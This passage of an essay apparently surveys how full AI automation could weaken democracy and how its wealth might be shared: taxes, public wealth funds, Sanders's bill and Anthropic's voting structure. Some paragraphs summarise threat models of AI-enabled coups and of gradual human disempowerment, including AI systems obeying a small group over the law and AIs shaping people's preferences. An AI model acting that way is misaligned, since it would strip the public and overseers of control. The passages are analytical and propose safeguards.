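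His explanation comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Elites resist democracy because voters may take their wealth, so they resist less when they have less to fear from voters or more to fear from a revolt. Industrialisation reduced the first fear and increased the second. Land is easy to divide among peasants, but splitting up a car factory would ruin it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrial elites also needed educated workers, so they gained from tax-funded schools. Meanwhile, workers gathered in cities, where they could organise, and governments needed mass armies whose soldiers could demand something in return.

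Garfinkel thinks full automation would undo most of this. Strikes and draft resistance would have no effect, machines could suppress protests, and owners would gain nothing from educating the public. Voters would also ask for more redistribution, because wealth would be very unequal and nobody could claim to have earned it. Garfinkel sees the industrial age as a period with the right conditions for democracy, between two long periods in which it can barely survive.

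His theory also includes a reason for elites to be less afraid. Trammell and Patel expect capital to become easier to move between countries after automation, because robot factories could go anywhere. By Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, that would make owners more tolerant of elections, but only because voters could take less from them. A reader of Garfinkel's essay pointed out that it offers only a few examples of trends that reversed after two centuries, which is little evidence of how often such trends last. Garfinkel says that nobody can make confident predictions about this.

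*Tearing at the Seams*, a review of competing explanations of how democracies arose and lasted, similarly concludes that the greatest dangers are large-scale automation of work and rising inequality. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning argue that governments answer to citizens partly because citizens pay for them. If AI companies paid for the state instead, they argue, citizens would become its clients, and by the time citizens needed a larger share of AI wealth, the companies might be strong enough to avoid paying.

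### The intelligence curse

Countries that depend on oil or minerals offer a partial test of these ideas, because their governments earn money without needing much from their people. Many of them have grown more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI would have the same effect on rich countries. A state invests in schools, courts and roads partly because productive citizens pay more tax, and that reason disappears if the money comes from data centres instead.

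Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how different the results can be. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, the deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine use, explain the difference by arguing that rulers built a welfare state when they feared revolt and otherwise had no reason to.

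Drago and Laine think this way out will close, because AI would help governments find opponents early and automated forces would be hard to overthrow. They see more hope in Norway's example. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each Norwegian, but the country was a stable democracy with honest officials decades before it found oil. A study they cite by Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those already fairly democratic did not.

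This evidence supports their remedy more than their diagnosis. The countries most likely to collect the income from AI include long-established democracies, which resemble Norway more than Equatorial Guinea. But Norway still needed its people as workers, soldiers and officials, and a fully automated state would not need them.

Anyone can test the theory against government revenue figures. Taxes on companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If revenue from AI companies moved rich countries towards the Norwegian and Saudi shares, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

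### Losing control gradually or suddenly

The intelligence curse assumes that powerful people stay in charge and stop caring about the rest. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, describes a wider loss of human influence. It argues that economies, cultures and governments have served human interests partly because they needed people to run them. As machines replace people in all three, the reasons to serve people weaken, and the changes reinforce each other. For example, a company that earns its money from machines would lobby for rules that suit those machines. Nobody needs to plan this, because replacing people can be cheaper and better for whoever does it.

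In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Kulveit says that people control the state not only through money but also because they do its thinking, staff its security services, vote, and could revolt. He expects all of these to weaken at about the same time as the labour share falls. Elections would weaken because officials and soldiers would no longer be people who could refuse to go along with a government that ignored the result. He also expects AIs to shape what people want, in which case neither voting nor owning shares would protect them.

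In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power suddenly. Taking or keeping power by force has always required the cooperation of many people, and their refusal has often stopped it. A small group in a government or company could instead rely on AI systems that obey it rather than the law. The danger is greater if nobody else has systems as strong. The paper's recommended safeguards include making AI systems refuse to help with such seizures and ensuring that no one person directs the strongest systems alone.

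These two arguments point to different remedies. If the danger is a small group holding too much power, spreading control among many people and institutions helps. If the danger is the gradual replacement of people, a thousand competing owners could cause it as easily as five, because competition pushes each of them to use machines instead.

### Replies to the pessimists

The political scientist Carles Boix thinks democracies may cope with AI. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021), he expects AI to divide owners and highly skilled workers from everyone else, but argues that faster growth and capable governments may limit the damage. His argument is plausible while many people still have work, but it applies less to a world where even the highly skilled have lost their leverage.

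Trammell and Patel accept that workers will lose their importance to production but argue that democracy could still survive. People can have power because others need them, or because they can do enough damage that others must take account of them. The second kind of power may stay widely spread after the first has gone. Trammell and Patel hope that societies can deliberately give people enough power to demand a say in laws, but not enough to threaten everyone. They compare this to people going to the gym to stay fit once machines had taken over heavy work.

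Kulveit objects that the means of destruction individuals might obtain endanger other people more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. He adds that if ordinary people could threaten a government, it would have a reason to control them more tightly or to want fewer of them. These objections are strong against relying on fear but weaker against the general idea of design, which could also mean broad ownership, independent courts or requiring soldiers to approve orders. Trammell and Patel say little about such arrangements beyond redistributing capital.

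Pensions suggest that people don't need to be productive to receive a share of the wealth, as long as they can vote. Rich democracies have for decades paid large sums to people who no longer work, and no government has found it easy to cut them. But most voters either draw a pension or hope to, and today's workers fund pensions through their taxes. Pensions show how powerful the vote can be, but not that elections would survive if governments needed neither taxpayers nor soldiers.

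None of the replies rules out the outcome pessimists fear. Together, they shift the question from whether people can work to whether institutions built while people still had leverage would last once that leverage was gone.

### Many existing owners or a few developers

Who owns the capital also affects that question. In one version of an automated economy, existing capital holders keep roughly their present share of everything. In another, the founders and staff of a few AI developers own half of all capital, and everyone else's holdings shrink in proportion. The real world would probably fall between these, since outside investors own about 70% of Anthropic. Five tests help compare the two versions.

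**Number of independent holders.** The Gini coefficient is a poor measure of how many people have a say. A better one is the effective number of holders:

**effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squares of each holder's share)**

In the earlier example of 100 equal owners among 1,000 people, the effective number of owners is 100. If five newcomers take half the wealth, it falls to about 19, while the Gini rises only from 0.90 to 0.94. The number of people whose agreement matters can therefore fall sharply even when the Gini rises only slightly.

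The number of holders overstates diversity when they want the same thing. California's billionaires readily united against a tax on billionaires, while the AI developers, though far fewer, funded opposite sides in the dispute over regulation. Many small shareholders also leave their votes to fund managers. Existing ownership still does better on this test, but by less than the number of holders implies.

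**Accountability.** This test is whether outsiders can make the holder answer for a decision. AI developers have sometimes had to answer to their own employees. Google left Project Maven, the military programme behind the targeting system, after thousands of staff protested in 2018. In 2026 Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected. But this pressure works only while a company needs its employees, and AI developers may be among the first to need fewer of them. Older industries have a small advantage here because their regulators have long experience of them. Neither AI developers nor older industries have to answer to people who own nothing, except through governments.

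**Reversibility.** Shares are easy to tax or divide as long as a government can enforce its laws. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work away from Anthropic in about six months, which was possible because Anthropic had rivals. After full automation, either pattern of ownership could last for generations. Control by a few developers would be harder to undo, because the courts, tax offices and armies responsible for undoing it might be using those developers' systems.

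Shifting capital to AI developers could reduce expected inequality, but only if they are likely enough to give much of it away. Suppose the top 1% would receive 51% of capital income under existing ownership, which matches their present share of corporate stock. If a few developers took half of all capital, the top 1%, which would then include those developers, would receive about 75%. If the developers then gave 80% of their half to the whole population equally, the figure would fall to about 36%. The shift therefore lowers the expected top share only if the chance of such a gift is above 62%. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their own equity, but nobody has promised to spread it equally, and the founders and staff of other developers have mostly made no such pledge.

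If AI wealth stays with existing owners, the worst case resembles a permanent landed aristocracy, with a large class of hereditary owners and a majority who depend on what those owners allow. If that wealth goes to a few developers, the worst case is a group small enough to agree in private that controls the systems governments rely on. The aristocracy would be very bad, but it would leave the majority more openings than the smaller group would, because aristocrats could quarrel and some might side with the majority, as has happened before.

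### How the weights change the verdict

The table shows these judgments as scores from −5 to +5, where positive scores favour leaving wealth with existing holders and negative scores favour the developers. The first column assumes that existing owners act independently and that developers give most of their wealth away. The second assumes that existing owners all run their companies on the same few developers' AI. The third assumes that existing owners act independently and that developers keep their money.

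| Test | Independent owners, generous developers | Dependent owners, generous developers | Independent owners, developers who keep their wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of independent holders | +3 | +1 | +3 |
| Accountability | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Reversibility | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| Expected inequality | −4 | −4 | +2 |
| Worst case | +4 | +1 | +4 |

The scores are rough, and another person could reasonably change any of them by a point or two. They are useful for seeing which disagreements matter. The next table gives the weighted average, first with equal weights and then with half the weight on one test and the rest split equally among the other four.

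| Half the weight on | Independent owners, generous developers | Dependent owners, generous developers | Independent owners, developers who keep their wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single test (equal weights) | +1.2 | −0.2 | +2.4 |
| Number of independent holders | +1.9 | +0.3 | +2.6 |
| Accountability | +1.1 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Reversibility | +1.5 | +0.3 | +2.3 |
| Expected inequality | −0.8 | −1.6 | +2.3 |
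| Worst case | +2.3 | +0.3 | +3.0 |

If developers keep their wealth, existing ownership scores better on every test, so it comes out ahead under any weighting. If developers give their wealth away and existing owners act independently, developer ownership scores better overall only when expected inequality gets more than about 38% of the weight. The two score about the same on most rows of the middle column. Spreading out shares does little to spread out power if every owner depends on the same few systems.

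Someone who cares mostly about income equality and trusts the pledges can therefore welcome a transfer to AI developers, but should still want the gifts made irrevocable before the transfer is complete, because the case for it depends on them. Someone who cares mostly about avoiding the worst case should oppose the transfer, but should worry at least as much about who supplies the AI that existing owners use. For anyone persuaded by Kulveit, which group of humans owns the wealth matters less than whether people keep control of the machines.

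Drago and Laine, like Huang and Manning, would instead stress timing, because institutions that share income and institutions that limit power are both easier to build while governments still need workers. Someone who values both equality and the dispersal of power also has no reason to accept either world as it stands. A tax that spreads existing owners' capital more widely would reduce expected inequality without handing control to a smaller group, whereas transferring capital to a few people who then make gifts from it puts power in their hands first and relies on their goodwill afterwards.

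## Public policies that would spread the gains

Governments can spread the income from AI by redistributing money or shares. In the simplest case, a government taxes all income at the same rate and pays the money back in equal amounts. The gap between any two people's incomes then shrinks by the tax rate while average income stays the same, so the Gini coefficient falls by the same fraction. If full automation raised the American income Gini to 0.75, a 44% tax would bring it back to 0.42, the current figure before redistribution. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, put all American taxes at about 25% of GDP, and governments already need that money for pensions, schools and defence.

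This arithmetic assumes that the tax does not change how much the economy produces. Whether that is true depends on what the government taxes.

### Who would pay a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel argue that essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality is a global, highly progressive tax on capital or capital income. They want governments to spread ownership as well as income, because ownership brings power. If only income mattered, they say, the state might as well own all the capital and share the proceeds.

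They admit that the tax would slow growth more than it does now. Growth in rich countries today comes mainly from labour-saving technology, but in a fully automated economy it would come from saving and building more machines. Suppose capital earns 20% a year and its owners save 90% of their income, so the capital stock grows by 18% a year. A 30% tax on that income would cut growth to 12.6%, and after 30 years the capital stock would be about a quarter as large as it would have been without the tax.

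Owners could also move their capital abroad. Tax havens stay small today because a country needs many workers to produce much, so other governments can punish a haven at little cost to themselves. A haven that used robots instead of workers might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel add that capital could operate in international waters or in space, where no country collects taxes. They hope, tenuously by their own account, that AI will make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce.

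Albrecht thinks that even a perfectly coordinated tax on capital would fail while labour still matters, because savers can respond by saving less. If they insist on a 3% return after tax, capital must earn more than 3% before tax, which happens only when there is less of it. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall.

In the earlier example of Albrecht's middle case, the elasticity of substitution is 2, capital loses 5% of its value each year, and the capital share settles at 60%. Suppose the government takes half of capital's income after depreciation and gives all of it to workers, who own no capital. The table shows how large the effect could be if savers insist on a 3% return after tax, and if they instead keep the same amount of capital whatever it earns.

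| Long-run effect of the tax | Savers insist on 3% after tax | Savers keep the same capital |
|---|---|---|
| Capital stock | falls 73% | unchanged |
| Output | falls 50% | unchanged |
| Wages | fall 29% | unchanged |
| Wages plus payments | fall 14% | rise 28% |

Real savers probably lie between the two. In Moll and colleagues' model, for example, people hold more capital only if it earns a higher return, so owners would bear part of the tax. The losses would also take time to appear. A warehouse lasts for decades, but if investors stopped replacing AI chips, they would have far fewer useful ones within a few years.

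Albrecht's objection gets stronger, up to a point, as machines improve. If the capital share would have settled at 87.5% without the tax, the same calculation gives workers a 49% loss even after the payments, because investment responds more strongly when machines replace people easily. The objection fails once machines are perfect substitutes for workers. A worker then earns what a machine would cost, however many machines there are, so lower investment doesn't reduce wages and the payments leave workers better off.

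The two sides also measure different things. In the 14% example, the tax makes workers poorer but narrows the gap between them and the owners, whose income falls by much more. Someone who cares mainly about equality or power could still support it, but someone who cares mainly about workers' living standards should want to wait or use a different tax. Albrecht cites the economist Basil Halperin's point that governments could tax consumption or land instead.

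### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood recommend a consumption tax as the main source of revenue once AI has displaced most labour. Taxes on wages would no longer raise enough. In their model, the most that a wage tax can raise is:

**maximum revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε × (1 − α))**

Here α is the capital share and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to after-tax pay. With an ε of 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when the capital share is 40%, but under 10% when it is 90%.

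A constant consumption tax does not discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or in 20 years. Korinek and Lockwood show that it has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time levy on the wealth people hold when the tax begins. For instance, a tax that adds 50% to every price is equivalent to taking a third of wages and a third of existing wealth. Owners cannot avoid the levy by saving less, since they have already built up the wealth.

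Once people no longer earn wages, a consumption tax cannot discourage work, so the best policy in the model is to set the tax as high as possible and return the money equally. If the tax made everything cost ten times its pre-tax price, nine-tenths of all spending would fund the equal payments, and people's consumption would be almost the same whatever they owned. In practice, people would avoid such a tax by trading on black markets or making things at home. Korinek and Lockwood therefore allow for adding a moderate tax on capital income when governments cannot raise the consumption tax any further.

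The weakness of a consumption tax is that it collects little from people who spend little. An owner with $10 billion who earns 20% a year and spends $50 million would pay $25 million under a 50% consumption tax, which is 1.25% of that year's income. A 30% tax on capital income would take $600 million. The family would pay more if it later spent the fortune, but Trammell and Patel object that a flat consumption tax would still let ownership become completely concentrated in the meantime.

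Korinek and Lockwood also consider an economy in which AI systems own the capital, or it belongs to a few people who already have everything they want. Almost nothing would then be spent on human consumption, so a consumption tax would raise little. They compare the best policy to harvesting a growing tree. In the simplest version, the government takes about 4% of the AI-owned capital each year, the rate at which people are usually thought to discount the future.

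If that capital could otherwise grow by 20% a year, a 4% tax would fund consumption equal to 4.8% of the initial stock in the first year, and this payment would grow by about 15% a year. Less patient people would choose a tax of about 11%. Their payment would start at nearly 13% of the initial stock but grow by only 7% a year, so the payment from the lower tax would overtake it after about 14 years. Either tax would work only if governments could still collect money from the owners of nearly everything.

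### Inheritance, land and rents

Trammell and Patel think governments should tax large inheritances more heavily than other capital. People seem to care less about money for their heirs than about money for themselves, and around half of what they leave is savings they did not live long enough to spend. An inheritance tax should therefore reduce saving by less than a tax on capital people hold while alive. The revenue could top up small inheritances, starting with a payment to every newborn.

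An inheritance tax would need a very high rate to keep the fastest-growing fortunes from outgrowing the economy. If a family's wealth grows by 18% a year and the economy by 10%, the fortune becomes about eight times as large relative to the economy in 30 years. A tax collected once every 30 years would have to take 88% to cancel that increase. Much longer lives or trusts that never end would postpone the tax, perhaps forever.

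Governments could instead slow the growth of fortunes directly. Trammell and Patel suggest a minimum rate of spending for rich individuals, like the one American foundations already have. If the state confiscated any shortfall, this would be a 100% tax on saving above a limit. Gentler options include helping small investors pool their money and making it easier for fast-growing private companies to list their shares.

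Land can't move abroad to avoid a tax, and taxing it does not reduce the supply. But nobody would want to own land on which the tax exceeded the rent, and natural resources provide only about 5% of income. If governments took all of that income and shared it equally, each person would receive about 5% of the average income. It would also be difficult to separate the value of a field from that of its irrigation system. Energy is easier to tax, because electricity meters already record how much each data centre uses.

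Taxing part of AI rents, the income from scarce AI technology beyond what is needed to cover its costs, would not deter an investor who would have funded the company without that income. But these rents are hard to identify. Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into each of ten AI developers, nine fail and the tenth returns $12 billion. The surviving company seems to have earned enormous rents, but the investor has made only $2 billion on $10 billion. A 90% tax on the winner's $11 billion gain would turn this into a large loss, and fewer people would fund the next ten companies. Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing only returns above what investors needed to expect when they invested, which tax officials would have to estimate.

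### Taxes on machines and on the use of AI

A tax on chips or robots is a tax on capital, so, as long as people still work, it has the drawback that Albrecht describes. A token tax instead applies to AI output, which companies sell by the token. Korinek and Lockwood think this could work like an ordinary sales tax if it applied only to final customers. A household that pays for an AI tutor would pay the tax, but a law firm that uses AI to draft contracts would not, because taxing the firm would discourage it from using AI to cut costs.

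Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to reduce inequality at first, perhaps by more than a capital tax would, because ownership of AI software is concentrated. But this effect would fade as software's share of income shrank. The table applies a 50% tax to the earlier illustration of how software and hardware divide income.

| AI thinking per unit of human thinking | Raised by taxing AI software (% of national income) | Raised by taxing physical capital (% of national income) |
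|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 28.6 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| 9 | 5.9 | 43.5 |
| 99 | 0.7 | 49.3 |

A developer could shrink the tax base further by charging little for its AI and profiting elsewhere, for example on hardware sold with the software. If one developer kept a lasting monopoly, however, software income would not fade, and a token tax would continue to reach some of that developer's AI rents.

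Growiec and colleagues compare the long-run effects on inequality of the policies in their survey. Under full automation, a tax on capital, chips or robots that pays for equal grants narrows income gaps but leaves ownership unchanged. Consumption and land taxes also narrow income gaps, but the effect is weaker or less certain. A token tax changes nothing in the long run. Giving people capital is the only policy that narrows gaps in both income and ownership.

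The survey also covers a plan by Thomas Larsen and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which governments cap the production of chips and robots, auction permits to build them and pay the revenue to citizens. This is economically similar to a capital tax but would be harder to evade, because owners would have to pay before building anything. The cap would require agreement among all countries that could otherwise build without permits.

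### Cash, services or capital

Universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Experiments have mostly found that it improves well-being and has little effect on how much people work, according to Growiec and colleagues, but no country has adopted one permanently. In a fast-growing economy, a fixed payment would quickly become trivial relative to average income. If average income grew by 10% a year, a payment that began at a fifth of it would be worth about 1% of it after 30 years. Growiec and colleagues therefore want payments to rise with capital income, but they expect owners of capital to lobby against this.

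Universal basic capital would give everyone assets that pay an income, such as shares in an index fund. Its advantage is that payments rise automatically as companies earn more. Growiec and colleagues argue that people must not be able to sell these assets or acquire other people's, or ownership would become concentrated again.

Even then, the public's share would last only if enough of its income were reinvested. Suppose citizens own half of all capital and spend everything it earns, while private owners earn 20% a year and reinvest half. The citizens' share would fall from 50% to about 5% in 30 years. Companies could prevent this by reinvesting profits before paying dividends, since every shareholder's holding would then grow at the same rate. A government fund could prevent it by paying out only part of its return.

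*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the schemes by how much control over capital they give citizens. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that could do people's jobs. The table follows the paper's order, from least control to most, and the last column adds one way each scheme could fail.

| Scheme | What citizens control | How it could fail |
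|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | Donors stop giving |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for the government that taxes owners | Politicians cut payments, or owners move capital abroad |
| Public wealth fund | Shares that the state holds for them | Officials use the fund for their own purposes |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, with votes if the scheme includes them | People sell, or leave their votes to fund managers |
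| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Devices that can shut down particular machines | Accidents, sabotage or blackmail |

A state that owns shares in a company collects dividends wherever the company moves, so a public fund is harder to escape than a tax. Kill switches are the extreme case of public control, meant to let citizens turn off machines much as workers once stopped work by striking. Trammell and Ho present the idea mostly to show how far control could go. They also warn that control cannot be ranked on a single scale. A fund that used its votes aggressively for the public might give citizens more influence than millions of small shareholders who never vote.

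If people wanted capital, the government could simply give them cash and let them buy it. Trammell and Ho compare this with the choice between cash and food stamps, and give three reasons why a government might hand out capital instead:

- Many people might save too little, because they are used to a world in which they can live on their wages.
- Widespread ownership might protect everyone from domination by a few owners, including people who would rather spend the money.
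- A large fund can reach investments that small savers can't, and can do so more cheaply.

Like the example of pensions, they also suggest that the case against relying on cash may be too gloomy.

### Norway's and Alaska's funds

Norway taxes oil profits at 78% and puts the money into its public wealth fund, according to Huang and Manning. The fund is worth more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Governments aim to spend about 3% of it a year, roughly $9,000 per person, on public services instead of sending people cheques. The fund holds shares and other assets around the world, so Norway would receive income from foreign AI companies even if it built no AI of its own.

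Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly cash dividend from a permanent fund. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into the fund, which was worth more than $80 billion in 2025, or about $110,000 per resident. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off payment for energy costs, and $1,000 in 2025. In 2016 the governor halved it to help close a budget deficit, and the state's Supreme Court ruled that he could. The constitution protects the fund's capital, but the dividend depends on each year's budget.

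Both governments had an advantage that they would lack with AI, because oil companies have to drill where the oil is. Norway can take most of their profits without driving them away, but an AI developer can train its next model in another country. Huang and Manning therefore suggest that governments trade for a stake early, while owners still need things that governments can offer. For instance, a trucking company might hand over shares in return for permission to run driverless trucks, and the fund could pay the drivers the company replaced. Huang and Manning also mention a British proposal for AI bonds, which would pay citizens fixed interest and use some of the gains from the country's AI industry for a public dividend.

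### Proposals in the United States

The most ambitious American proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026. It would require companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales to make a one-time transfer of half their shares to a public fund. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and that a 5% dividend could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). A couple's payments would equal about 2.4% of the median household's income.

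The bill would transfer far more than the voluntary pledges by AI developers. If the shares came from American households in proportion to the stock they own, and the fund counted as everyone's equal property, the top 1% would hold about 30.6% of household wealth instead of 32.5%, and the poorer half would hold about 4.2% instead of 2.3%. The calculation leaves out foreign shareholders and any fall in share prices.

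The tax would affect new companies as well as existing wealth. A new company would have to give up half of its shares when its AI sales reached $200 million, so its founders and investors would expect to lose half of what they were building. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026) that the bill would undermine innovation. According to Wu's *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (2026), the tax would cover chip makers as well as AI developers. That would protect the fund if profits moved from software to hardware, as Growiec and colleagues expect.

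Congress is very unlikely to pass Bernie Sanders's bill for a 50% public stake in large AI companies. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gives it "virtually no chance", and IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) cites a congressional report warning that courts might find it unconstitutional.

Other proposals are smaller and less definite:

| Proposal | Terms | Status in late 2026 |
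|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stake | 5% of the company for the US government | Reported talks in July |
| Trump Accounts | Investment accounts for children, which AI shares could help fill | Treasury wants to enrol up to 60 million children automatically |
| Elon Musk's pledge | One SpaceX share for every American child in 2027 | Announced in October without details |
| Senator Elizabeth Warren's levy | A charge on AI firms to support displaced workers | Proposed |

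In April, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, describes later talks about a government stake in OpenAI itself. At OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth about $184 per American, and a 5% dividend on it would pay each person about $9 a year. The dividend would replace much income from work only if OpenAI grew enormously or many more companies contributed stakes.

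Musk's pledge would be worth about $10.7 billion, or $146 per child, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). Trump Accounts could hold the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to put any government stakes in AI companies into those accounts, which would be a limited form of universal basic capital. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a public wealth fund.

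The US government already owns shares in companies in other industries. Since the start of President Trump's second term, it has announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to buy them, worth around $30 billion in total, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. In August 2025 it paid $8.9 billion for a tenth of the chip maker Intel. That stake was worth as much as $61 billion at its peak and about $41 billion in October 2026. The public can gain a lot by buying before a boom, but the fall from the peak shows why a fund should not depend on a few companies. Mint also quotes an analyst who points out that the government has no chief investment officer to manage these holdings.

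Senators from both parties worry about how ownership would affect the government's judgement. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Debatable* that Angus King of Maine, an independent, asked whether the government would pass a rule that hurt the profits of a company it partly owned. Tim Kaine, a Democrat, said that companies already fear losing defence contracts to rivals in which the Pentagon holds a stake. Mike Rounds, a Republican, did not want the country tied to one developer when a better one might appear.

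Norway reduces these conflicts by limiting its fund to 10% of any listed company. A fund that holds a small part of thousands of companies has little reason to favour any of them, but it also has little say in what an AI developer does. Sanders wants the public to have that say, so under his proposal a seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. The president would nominate the commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, which would give whoever won elections strong influence over every large AI company.

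## How control is divided inside AI companies

If Sanders's public fund held half of Anthropic's publicly traded voting shares and the company kept its present rules, the fund would still lose any ordinary shareholder vote in which the founders opposed it. All the publicly traded shares together carry 49.9% of the votes, so half of them would carry about 25%. The seven co-founders, who own about 13% of the company, cast the other 50.1% through a single share. The fund would also have no say over four of the seven directors, because a separate trust chooses them.

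### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic divides profits and votes among the classes as follows, according to its prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and the Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
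| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The founders keep 50.1% of the votes when Anthropic issues new shares. There are about 7.5 billion Class A votes, so the Class F share counts for about 7.53 billion. If Anthropic sold another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would count for about 8.53 billion. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes Anthropic's warning that buyers of Class A shares cannot change the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

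Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides, so any four can control it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, need two of the other five. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has no vote. Some decisions need more than a simple majority, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the Class A holders. For example, if one founder had left and the other six split evenly, a 60–40 vote among Class A holders would also split the Class F votes 60–40, and public investors would in effect decide.

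Four founders together own about 7% of Anthropic. If each kept only the required 2% of the voting shares they had at the listing, the four would own about 0.15% of the company and still control more than half of the general vote.

The number of people in control could also fall. If only three founders remained, two of them would make a majority. The arrangement starts to end once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. The company takes back the Class F share 450 days later, without paying for it. Class A holders would then elect three directors themselves, and the trust would keep its four.

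### What the trust can and cannot do

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and gave it the right to elect a growing share of the board, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). In February 2026, the trust gained the right to elect a majority, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The trust has places for five trustees, none of whom may have a financial interest in the company.

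NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive. They do not manage the company or vote on mergers and other general matters. To get a new chief executive, they would need at least four directors to vote for one, and they could replace any directors they had appointed who refused. But one of the four board seats the trust fills requires additional approval, so the trustees may not be free to fill all four as they like.

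The trust's majority on Anthropic's board also depends on filling its seats. In early October it had three directors, Reed Hastings of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis and the former White House official Chris Liddell, and its fourth seat was empty. The two Amodeis and an investor, Yasmin Razavi, held the other three seats, so the trust's directors could not outvote them even by voting together. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops, reports that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

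The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose their successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the company's board. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, according to the company's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. One of them was the AI researcher Paul Christiano. More recent trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; the national security expert Richard Fontaine; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. This gap matters because Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected the trust to concern itself mainly with extreme events.

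### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic said in 2023 that most changes to the trust would need the agreement of the trustees and of either the board or the other shareholders. It also described a "failsafe" that would let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes a voting threshold for such changes, which an outsider found in an earlier version of the company's charter. But loops checked the charter that Anthropic used just before its listing, found no way for shareholders to override the trust, and concluded that any such rule must be in the trust's own agreement, which is not public.

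Since the listing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. Employees' Class E votes depend mainly on their pledges to charity, so those who have pledged the most have the most say. This weakens the temptation to vote for personal profit, but the charities they chose would still receive more if the share price rose. The trust is therefore weakest when founders and employees agree, for instance on releasing a model that the trustees think is dangerous.

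The Class E shares expire when the Class F share does, so the trust would become much stronger after the founders left. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also become staggered, with only some seats up for election each year. This would slow any effort to replace the directors whom ordinary shareholders elect.

### Suppliers without votes

Amazon and Google own about 28% of Anthropic but have no general voting rights. Neither do Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC, which bought Class N shares alongside the listing. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when sold to an unrelated buyer, but those buyers could not outvote the founders either.

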